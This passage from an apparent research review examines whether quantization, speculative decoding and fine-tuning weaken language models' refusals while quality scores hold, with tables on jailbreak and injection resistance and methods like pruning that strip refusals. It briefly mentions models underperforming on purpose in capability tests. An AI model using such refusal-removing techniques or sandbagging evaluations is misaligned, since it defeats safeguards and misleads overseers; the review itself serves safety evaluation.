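The study also requires a measure of effect size to stay below 0.1. Kadadekar chose that cutoff after seeing the data, by taking about four times the largest value on AdvBench (0.024), and calls this circular. The jailbreak result in BF16 had a value of 0.054, so applying the same rule to all the tests would have given a cutoff of about 0.2. Because the cutoff was based on results from the same systems, staying below it can't count as passing a test.

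The result is also narrow. One person ran both studies, and the speculative-decoding study used a single version of vLLM and two model families. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 83.9% of harmful requests with speculative decoding, but Kadadekar never ran the model without it, so this rate has no baseline. Kadadekar makes no claim about temperatures above 0.

### A less reassuring result

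In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models at temperature 0 and found bigger changes. They compared the strict checks described above with six relaxed methods, which also accept some draft tokens that strict checking would reject. The safety tests had 200 prompts each and covered jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in other text to divert a model from its task).

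The researchers report how much of the large model's advantage over the draft model remained. The table converts their figures into ordinary scores, where higher is better. The last column averages the six relaxed methods over a range of settings.

| Test | Large model | Alone | Strict checks | Relaxed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| Jailbreaks resisted | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
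| Injections resisted | Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| Injections resisted | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 81.7% | 64.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen3-8B | 85.4% | 83.0% | 79.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% |

Two of the four safety scores fell by about 7 points (about 14 of the 200 prompts) under strict checks, which should have changed only near-ties. Attack prompts may lie unusually close to the boundary between refusing and complying, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, may have labelled similar responses differently. A software fault is also possible. The researchers do not report repeating the ordinary run, which would have shown how much the scores vary by themselves. Until someone does this, Kadadekar's finding of almost no change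 cannot be assumed to hold for attack prompts on other systems.

The losses under relaxed checks are much larger. Scores fell by 15 to 26 points on the safety tests and by 3 to 6 on the capability tests. These losses are also easier to explain, because relaxed checks let some of the draft models' tokens into the response, and the draft models resisted only 3% to 20% of the attacks. Kadadekar also tested a relaxed method and found only 2 to 4 changed labels among 953 prompts per pair, but that method is almost as strict as ordinary checking at temperature 0.

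Zhang and colleagues traced most of the damage to the first few tokens, where a safety outcome depends heavily on a single choice, whereas errors in mathematics and programming can come from any part of the response. Strictly checking only the first token restored Qwen's resistance to jailbreaks, and checking the first four did so for Llama, with almost no loss of speed.

Relaxed checks affect response length as well as safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Acceptance Is Not Speed* that responses at the most relaxed settings were on average 1.54 times as long, which cancelled much of the expected gain in speed.

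### Faults and differences between serving programs

Some speculative decoding systems fail because of bugs. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) describes two public implementations that produced repeated tokens or placeholder symbols when they handled more than one request at a time. They did not track token positions correctly when the requests had different lengths.

A benchmark score can miss subtler faults. Li and colleagues deliberately introduced one by adding 2 to the logits of every seventh token in most of the vocabulary, starting after 2,048 tokens of output. Accuracy changed by −1.6 points (95% interval −3.6 to +0.3), so the score alone didn't reveal the fault. They then compared each token with the large model's own top choice and found mismatches in 2.0% of tokens in the faulty system, compared with 0.73% in a sound one and 0.72% in the standard software. A token-by-token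 comparison like this would also help settle whether rounding or a bug caused the 7-point drops under strict checks.

The choice of serving program can also matter. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six programs running the same model weights. The success rate of jailbreaks against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by up to 8.9 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the differences between programs partly to their default settings, which testers can correct, and partly to rounding. Even within one program, switching only the software for the attention step changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

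## Does compression change refusals while quality scores hold?

Compression can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests while its quality scores barely change. The largest reported drops in refusals come from small open models, and may be partly due to how researchers measured refusals. Milder compression usually has little effect, and some compressed models refuse more than the originals.

### How quantization rounds a model

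Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. With b bits, the grid has 2ᵇ values. A common method spaces them evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group:

s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

rounded weight = min + s × round((w − min) / s)

Here w is the original weight and s is the distance between neighbouring grid values. Four bits give 16 values. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, s is 0.1, so 0.23 becomes 0.2 and 0.26 becomes 0.3. A single unusually large weight makes the rounding much coarser. If the largest weight were 6.7, s would be 0.5, and every weight between −0.05 and 0.45 would become 0.2.

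Three names come up repeatedly in this research:

- GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, with precision levels such as Q8_0 and Q2_K, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight.
- AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs before rounding, so that they lose less precision.
- GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error.

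Most compression methods are designed to keep the compressed model's output close to the original's on a small sample of ordinary text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this goal is incomplete. Safety training changes the probabilities of relatively few tokens, so a compressed model can match the original closely on average and still lose some of what that training added.

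An early study of trustworthiness in compressed models, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024), showed that compression can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, according to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026). Moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that all four compression methods they tried made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B less safe. They tested AWQ under sampling settings that weaken refusals. At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama rose from 29.8% to 42.4%, while its score in a conversation test fell from 6.65 to 6.51 out of 10. The share also rose to 39.1% at 8 bits, where the rounding steps are 17 times smaller, so rounding is unlikely to be the only cause.

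The other three methods fine-tune the model as part of compression. With ten harmless training examples, they raised Llama's rate under ordinary settings from 0.3% to 17–42% at 4 bits and 15–42% at 8 bits. The fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase, since the number of bits made little difference.

### Fifty-one combinations of model and format

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a stable quality score justifies skipping safety tests. The study covers six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using a range of GGUF precision levels and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Of its 51 combinations of model and format, six are baselines and 45 are compressed versions.

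Each version received 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and programming tasks. Three scores measured quality:

- BERTScore compares the words of a response with those of a reference answer, using numerical representations of their meaning.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order.
- A coherence score uses similar numerical representations of whole sentences.

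Another 468 prompts tested refusals of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. In a near-hidden danger, the refusal rate also falls by at least 10 points, but quality can fall by up to 5. Nine versions met the first definition and one met only the second. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

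| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
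| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

A developer who checked only BERTScore would probably have approved most of these versions. A quality check would have caught some other failures. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B's quality and refusal rate both fell under AWQ and GPTQ.

The smaller losses are less certain than the larger ones. Every refusal figure in the table is a multiple of 1/220, so the rates probably come from 220 prompts. If so, a loss of 11.36 points is a net change of 25 prompts. Three of the ten cases are within 2.3 points of the threshold, and a different set of prompts could move them across it.

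Most GGUF versions changed little. The last column below gives the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, for any model in each format, as scored by the study's main judge, Gemma 3 12B.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden or near-hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
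| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

#### Correlations that point both ways

For each model, Kadadekar also calculated how each quality score correlated with each safety score across the compressed versions. For all 36 pairs of scores, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. BERTScore and refusals, for example, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

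This result is weaker than it looks because each model has at most nine versions, so chance can easily decide the sign of a correlation. If quality and safety were unrelated and each of the six signs were a coin toss, all six would agree only 3% of the time, so nearly every pair would split. The splits therefore don't support using quality as a guide to safety, but they also don't show that better quality goes with worse safety in any particular model.

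### How solid are the ten cases?

Some of the losses in refusal rate are smaller when a judge labels the responses. The rates in the table of ten cases appear to come from matching stock phrases. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S version's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the 13.64-point loss in that format would not count as a hidden danger. No GPTQ version's rate changed by more than 51.4 points, so the 68.18-point loss in that format must also be smaller. The refusal rates from the two methods differed by as much as 65 points for one version of Mistral 7B.

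Phrase matching is especially risky here because a fixed list of phrases could miss some refusals and overstate how many were lost to compression. In the compressed versions that lost the most refusals, the remaining ones were longer and opened in more varied ways.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9%. Agreement was 91.1% on harmful requests and 73.8% on truthfulness. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. This makes the results less likely to depend on one judge's way of labelling, but it is hard to reconcile with the Q3_K_S figures. No human checked the labels.

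Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in roughly 4 bits, but the largest change was 2.7 points with Q4_K_M and over 50 with each of the other two. The rounding methods may explain this difference, but so may the software. The GGUF versions ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others, but each model had only one baseline. Some versions were therefore probably compared with a baseline run in a different program, which may format prompts differently. The two largest losses came with BERTScore gains of more than 8 points, which would be surprising if rounding were the only cause. Running the 16-bit model in each program would show how much of the change is due to compression.

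This study also defines "quality" narrowly. BERTScore and ROUGE-L reward similarity to a reference answer rather than correctness. For example, "The bridge opened on Monday" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 against "The bridge closed on Monday" because they share four of their five words in order, even though they say opposite things. For the ten cases, Kadadekar lists only BERTScore, so readers can't tell whether accuracy on a test such as MMLU also held.

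The quality scores might have risen because the compressed model refused less often. If the original 1-billion-parameter Llama sometimes declined harmless tasks or added long warnings, a version that always attempted an answer would produce text closer to the reference text. The study does not test this explanation.

The largest models in the study have about 7 billion parameters, and Kadadekar does not extend the conclusion to models of 13 billion or more. The study is good evidence that text similarity cannot replace a safety test for small compressed models, but weaker evidence that AWQ and GPTQ typically remove a large share of refusals.

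#### A screen based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar turned the change in refusal openings into a score called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). It combines the changes in four features:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening;
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals;
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings;
- the average length of a refusal.

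The index is a weighted sum of these changes, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest change in the study. Features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals get more weight. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average. Its index was 0.43. Kadadekar treats a score below 0.10 as low risk and 0.40 or more as high risk.

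The index put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in the low-risk group, and none of the ten dangerous versions was among them. The best single feature, the number of different openings, missed one of the ten. A simpler rule, to test every AWQ and GPTQ version and every GGUF version at 3 bits or below, would have covered all ten and left 22 versions untested.

The index needs recalibration before anyone uses it on other models, because its weights, scales and cutoffs all come from these 45 versions. Kadadekar recalculated the weights and scales with each version left out in turn, and the result held, but this was only a partial test because the four features and the cutoffs stayed the same. The index also fails when a model stops refusing altogether, because there are then no refusals to analyse. In one such comparison, between two unrelated models, the software returned a score of 0, which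 normally means low risk, along with a warning that data were missing.

Measurements inside the models were less useful for finding the dangerous versions. A pattern of internal activity linked to refusal kept almost the same direction in every AWQ and GPTQ version (similarity above 0.97 out of 1). Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in versions that kept their refusals.

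### Compressing the key-value cache

Operators can also compress the numbers that a model computes while it runs. For every token, each layer produces a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information it takes from that token. The server saves both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations this cache takes up a lot of memory, so operators often store it with fewer bits. The weights stay the same, but every new token then depends on rounded keys and values from earlier ones.

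Xu and colleagues tested cache quantization on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. For each harmful request that a model refused with a 16-bit cache, they recorded whether the model still refused with a compressed cache. A classifier labelled the responses and matched the final human labels on 94% of 200 checked cases.

With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B answered 22 of the 166 HarmBench requests it had originally refused (13.3%) and refused 15 that it had originally answered. Because these changes mostly offset each other, its refusal rate across all 320 requests fell by only seven refusals, from 51.9% to 49.7%. Other models responded differently, as the table shows.

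| Model | Cache | Test | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Original refusals that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 4-bit | HarmBench | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4-bit | AdvBench | 72.7% | 72.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | AdvBench | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | HarmBench | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4-bit | HarmBench | 66.9% | 69.4% | 1.4% |
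| Mistral-Small-24B | 3-bit | HarmBench | 63.4% | 78.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3-bit | HarmBench | 65.3% | 76.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | HarmBench | 62.5% | 18.1% | 85.5% |

Mixtral's refusal rate did not change, although the model answered 40 requests it had refused before. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer on average with a 3-bit cache, but it answered 25 requests it had originally refused. It also refused 30.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6%, so the extra refusals don't show better judgement.

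Some flips may have little to do with aggressive compression. Mixtral flipped on 15.8% of its HarmBench refusals with a 4-bit cache, but it also flipped on 10.0% with an 8-bit cache, which adds far less error. On many of these requests, the model may have been almost equally likely to refuse or comply. Repeating the 16-bit run with a different batch size would have given a useful baseline for how often refusals flip without compression.

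#### Did the quality scores really hold?

Xu and colleagues measure quality mainly by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the actual next token in ordinary text. Mistral-7B is their clearest example of a loss that barely shows in perplexity. A 4-bit cache raised its perplexity by only 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37, but flipped 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals.

Qwen-2.5-7B differs because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000 with a 4-bit cache, a failure that any quality check would have detected. With that cache, it was labeled as complying with most harmful requests but refusing 97% of harmless ones. A model that can barely predict text probably writes a lot of nonsense, and these labels mean little for such responses.

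Compression can also reduce capability before it reduces refusals. With a simulated 8-bit cache, the same Qwen model lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals, but its pass rate on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 59.9%.

The 8-bit formats in real serving software can cause more damage than this simulation suggests. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench prompts, and the model refused 99 of them with a 16-bit cache. Seven of those refusals flipped with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30 with another. Both formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of sizes, which leaves the first with three binary digits after the leading 1 and the second with two. Qwen was the most fragile model in the study, so these figures are not typical, but they show that "8-bit" alone is not enough to describe a test.

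### Deception and refusal in the same model

A compressed model can lose some safety behaviours and keep others. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B in BF16 with three compressed versions on 300 prompts per test. INT8 and INT4 store weights as 8-bit and 4-bit integers. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the responses.

| Version | Instructions followed | Everyday requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests fulfilled | Harmful requests fulfilled |
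|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 83.3% | 66.0% | 42.7% | 14.7% |
| INT8 | 80.3% | 62.7% | 47.0% | 13.3% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 62.3% | 45.3% | 11.0% |
| INT4 | 82.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

At INT4, the model went along with deceptive requests 11 points more often, although it followed instructions almost as well as before. The researchers suggest that subtle or morally ambiguous requests are more sensitive to compression than obviously harmful ones. The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose by 4.3 points, but that is only 13 prompts and could be due to chance. With AWQ and INT8, the model fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests than the original.

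Whether quality held at INT4 depends on the test. Instruction following fell by only 1 point, but accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.4 points and the share of real users' everyday requests fulfilled fell by 8.3. A developer who looked only at instruction following would have concluded that quality had held.

The AWQ result differs from those in the 51-combination study, where refusal rates fell by 16 to 62 points in the AWQ versions of three models. AWQ therefore does not have that effect on every small model. A direct replication with the same models and matched software would be more informative than testing another model.

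Broken text from a smaller model in the same study could be mistaken for a loss of safety. At INT4, Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfil 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%, but the share of responses with heavy repetition also rose, from 3% to 42%. Asked for an insult, the model repeated variations on a sentence about "insinuating". A response like this contains no refusal, but it is also useless to the user. Agnihotri and colleagues detected such responses by counting how many three-word sequences were repeats, a check that takes little compute and would help in any study of heavily compressed models.

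### Repairs

#### More precision where it matters

For the key-value cache, Xu and colleagues keep more precision in the parts that affect refusals. They first compress one layer at a time to find the most sensitive one. In Qwen-2.5-7B, compressing the first layer alone to 3 bits flipped 69% of refusals in a small test set. They then check whether outliers are the problem, by comparing one shared grid for the whole layer with a separate grid for each channel (one position in the key or value):

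reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate grids / flip rate with a shared grid)

If a shared grid flips 20% of refusals and separate grids flip 5%, the reduction is 75%. A large reduction suggests that a few channels with large values had stretched the shared grid and erased small differences that refusals depend on, much as the weight of 6.7 did in the earlier example. The usual fix is a separate grid for each group of 64 channels. When the reduction is smaller, keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits may work better. The whole diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

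The table shows the share of original AdvBench refusals that flipped before and after the repair.

| Model | Cache | Repair | Before | After | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | Groups of 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | Groups of 64 channels | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
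| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | Groups of 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% |

The wrong repair can have almost no effect or make the problem worse. Using groups of 64 channels left Qwen's flip rate at 88.2% and, in one diagnostic test, raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 46%. The successful repairs also reduce rounding error in general, so they probably restore much of the model's other behaviour as well as its refusals.

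#### Changing the goal of compression

Wee and colleagues build safety into the compression of weights and activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes. Their method uses two reference models, the finished one and the earlier version without safety training. It minimises

loss = D(finished, compressed) − α × D(earlier, compressed)

where D is the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities. The first term pulls the compressed model towards the finished one, and the second pushes it away from the earlier one. The second term covers only the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two references, because using the whole vocabulary made the method unstable when α was large.

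SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so it doesn't directly measure refusals. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on it at 16 bits, 57.5 with the best standard 4-bit method and 60.1 with the new one. The new method recovered about half of the loss, and its average accuracy on 11 other tests was about the same as the standard method's. For Qwen2-7B, it recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost on SafetyBench, but it also did better than the standard methods in a jailbreak test.

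Chen and colleagues repair a model after compression. They use the original model to create examples of safe responses, then train the compressed model to prefer them, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that this restores safety to the original level with little effect on usefulness. The disadvantage is that every compression requires another round of training.

Quantization can even restore refusals that a model had lost. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) started with versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had become less safe through fine-tuning, in most cases on data that included harmful examples. They chose 8-bit quantization settings meant to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the settings were meant to move that activity to the side of a boundary where the original model's activity had been.

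The average harmfulness score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on MMLU went from 47.9% to 47.2%. The procedure took less than 40 minutes on one consumer GPU. MMLU does not measure whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless requests, a likely side effect of pushing it towards refusal.

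## Can capability scores show that safety was preserved?

An unchanged capability score is weak evidence that a model still refuses what it refused before. A low score can be good evidence that the model is unable to help with a dangerous task. These two claims are easy to confuse because testers often use the same kinds of test to support both.

### Unable or unwilling

To show that a model is unable to do something, testers first have to get its best performance, which is called elicitation. Under the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers should match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers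 approach elicitation. Reported methods include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in tests about weapons, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model still fails, it matters little whether it refuses, because it lacks the dangerous capability.

Refusals distort such tests, since a model that declines a question scores no better than one that doesn't know the answer. The Code therefore asks developers to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, and enough engineering time to find refusals that artificially lower the score. A good test of dangerous capability should give the same result whether or not the released model refuses. If the score is 40% before and after an update, the model probably knows as much as it did before, but the update could have removed every refusal.

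### What would make an unchanged score reassuring

An unchanged score is useful evidence about refusals only if changes that leave capability intact rarely reduce safety. Let L mean that a change lowered safety and H that the capability score held. The quantity that matters is

P(L | H) = P(L and H) / P(H)

Suppose 20 of 100 updates lower safety, and the capability score holds in 8 of those 20 and in 72 of the other 80. Of the 80 updates where the score holds, 8 (10%) lowered safety. Checking capability therefore cuts the risk that an update lowered safety from 20% to 10%, but a developer who then skipped the safety tests would still release those 8 updates.

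Whether capability scores can show that safety was preserved depends on the kind of change. Kadadekar tested 45 compressed versions of models. At most 42 kept their quality score within 2 points of the original, and the refusal rate of nine of those fell by at least 10 points. P(L | H), the share of versions that lost safety among those that kept their quality score, was therefore at least 21%. None of the 22 GGUF versions with 4 bits or more had such a loss, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, and the 22 versions came from only six models. Any reassurance for these versions also comes mostly from the compression being mild, and the quality score adds little.

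Kadadekar sets a different condition, that quality and safety must move in the same direction in every model family, but this is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. If refusals fell 10 points for every point of quality lost, the two would be perfectly correlated in every family, but a version that lost 1.5 points of quality would pass a 2-point limit despite losing 15 points of refusals. If neither score moves by more than noise, the signs of the correlations will be random, but nobody who relied on the quality score would be misled. Counting the safety losses among versions that pass the quality limit is a more direct check.

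### Why the two scores can separate

Ordinary capability tests contain no harmful requests, so they can't detect a change that affects only how a model responds to such requests. Even two safety tests can give opposite results for the same model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Llama-3.1-8B further on mathematics problems. The trained model gave far fewer harmful responses than the original on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, but more on another, BeaverTails-Intent. If results on one set of harmful prompts are a poor guide to results on another, scores on mathematics questions are likely to be a worse guide.

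Refusals could also have narrower margins than benchmark answers, so that the same disturbance would flip more of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Across 15 small models, changing the batch size altered labels on safety and capability items about equally often. Speculative decoding with relaxed checks lowered safety scores far more than capability scores, but the draft models were unsafe, which may explain part of the gap.

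Averages also hide rare failures. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts, ten in each of 44 categories of harm. If an update made a model answer all ten prompts in a category it used to refuse, such as help with terrorism, its overall refusal rate would fall by only 2.3 points, and its mathematics score might not change.

Some changes affect refusals more than they affect task skill. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from experiments that fine-tune a finished model (train it further on new examples) or remove selected weights.

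### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 gave more harmful responses on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how repeatable this is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of the same two collections that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. The share of SORRY-Bench requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially for every combination of model and collection.

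The size of the rise varied with the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. A researcher who trained one model with a new protective method and one without it could easily mistake a gap of this size for the method's effect.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama had produced, then trained Llama on those. Harmfulness rose much less, and after one pass through the Dolly dataset it was lower than in the original model. The training procedure was the same, so most of the damage must come from the content or style of the human-written answers.

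#### When task accuracy rises

A comparison of safety with skill needs both measurements on the same models, which much of the research on fine-tuning omits. Vishnubhotla and colleagues made both. They fine-tuned four open models on four tasks with checkable answers:

- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems;
- Science10k, science questions answered with written reasoning;
- ARC, school science questions answered with a single letter;
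- BoolQ, reading questions answered with true or false.

They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For each combination they kept the version with the highest accuracy, as a developer would. Accuracy rose in all 16 cases, by 3 to 54 percentage points. The table shows what share of the responses to 1,840 harmful prompts a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled harmful.

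| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Harmfulness rose in 11 of the cases where accuracy improved and fell in five. Eight of the 11 increases were smaller than 3 points. The two largest, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are unreliable. These models had learned to reply with one letter and often replied that way to harmful requests, and Llama Guard labelled many of those meaningless replies unsafe. The third large increase, for the small Llama model on BoolQ, followed similar training on one-word answers.

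The study is therefore weak evidence that harmless fine-tuning causes large safety losses in these models, but better evidence that task accuracy can't show whether safety improved or declined. Its accuracy figures also measure only the trained task, not general ability. Part of the accuracy gain came from learning the answer format. Before training, the small Llama model scored 19% on ARC, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

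The study also compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts the trained weights afterwards if they stray too far from the changes that safety training originally made. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.5% with ordinary LoRA and 67.8% with SafeLoRA, but the share of harmful responses was 6.9% with ordinary LoRA and 3.2% with SafeLoRA. Anyone who saw only the accuracy scores would have missed this difference in safety. SafeLoRA isn't a general solution, however. On Science10k, it lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points for the Llama models and made both accuracy and safety worse for the larger Qwen model.

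Even the choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, the share of its responses that Llama Guard labeled harmful fell between the first and fifth passes, while the share that a second classifier labeled compliant kept rising. Both can be right, since a response can comply with a request without being harmful.

Deliberate attacks show more clearly that a model can lose safety without losing skill. In a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Fraser and colleagues, training on 100 malicious examples removed a model's safeguards but left its other abilities intact, so a capability test would not have detected the change.

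### Weights that matter more to refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked whether safety depends on its own small part of a model. In two Llama 2 chat models, they identified and removed parts that mattered to refusals but little to ordinary tasks. They measured performance on ordinary tasks as average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and everyday knowledge.

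Removing less than 3% of the weights made the 7-billion-parameter model answer almost every harmful request, while accuracy, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. One smaller edit left accuracy at 58%, yet the model no longer refused 71 of 100 harmful requests under normal conditions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response lacked standard refusal phrases, so some of the 71 responses may have been unhelpful answers or unusually worded refusals. Still, an edit can remove most of a model's stock refusals without visibly changing its capability score.

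However, safety and capability are not fully separate. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%, close to what guessing would give on these tests. A capability test would have detected this change.

The researchers deliberately searched for edits that reduce refusals while preserving skill, so their results show that this can happen, not how often it happens by accident. Fine-tuning may not need to change the weights they identified. With no weights frozen, training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples led to apparent compliance with 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the two-thirds of weights most important to safety only lowered this to 89%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. These results come from one family of models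 released in 2023, and newer safety training may be less concentrated in particular weights.

### The correlation across models

The best argument for a link between capability and safety comes from comparing models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests. They combined these into a single capability score, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models (about 71%). They then calculated its rank correlation with scores on each of many safety tests, where higher always means safer.

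| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attack text | −0.28 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
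| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

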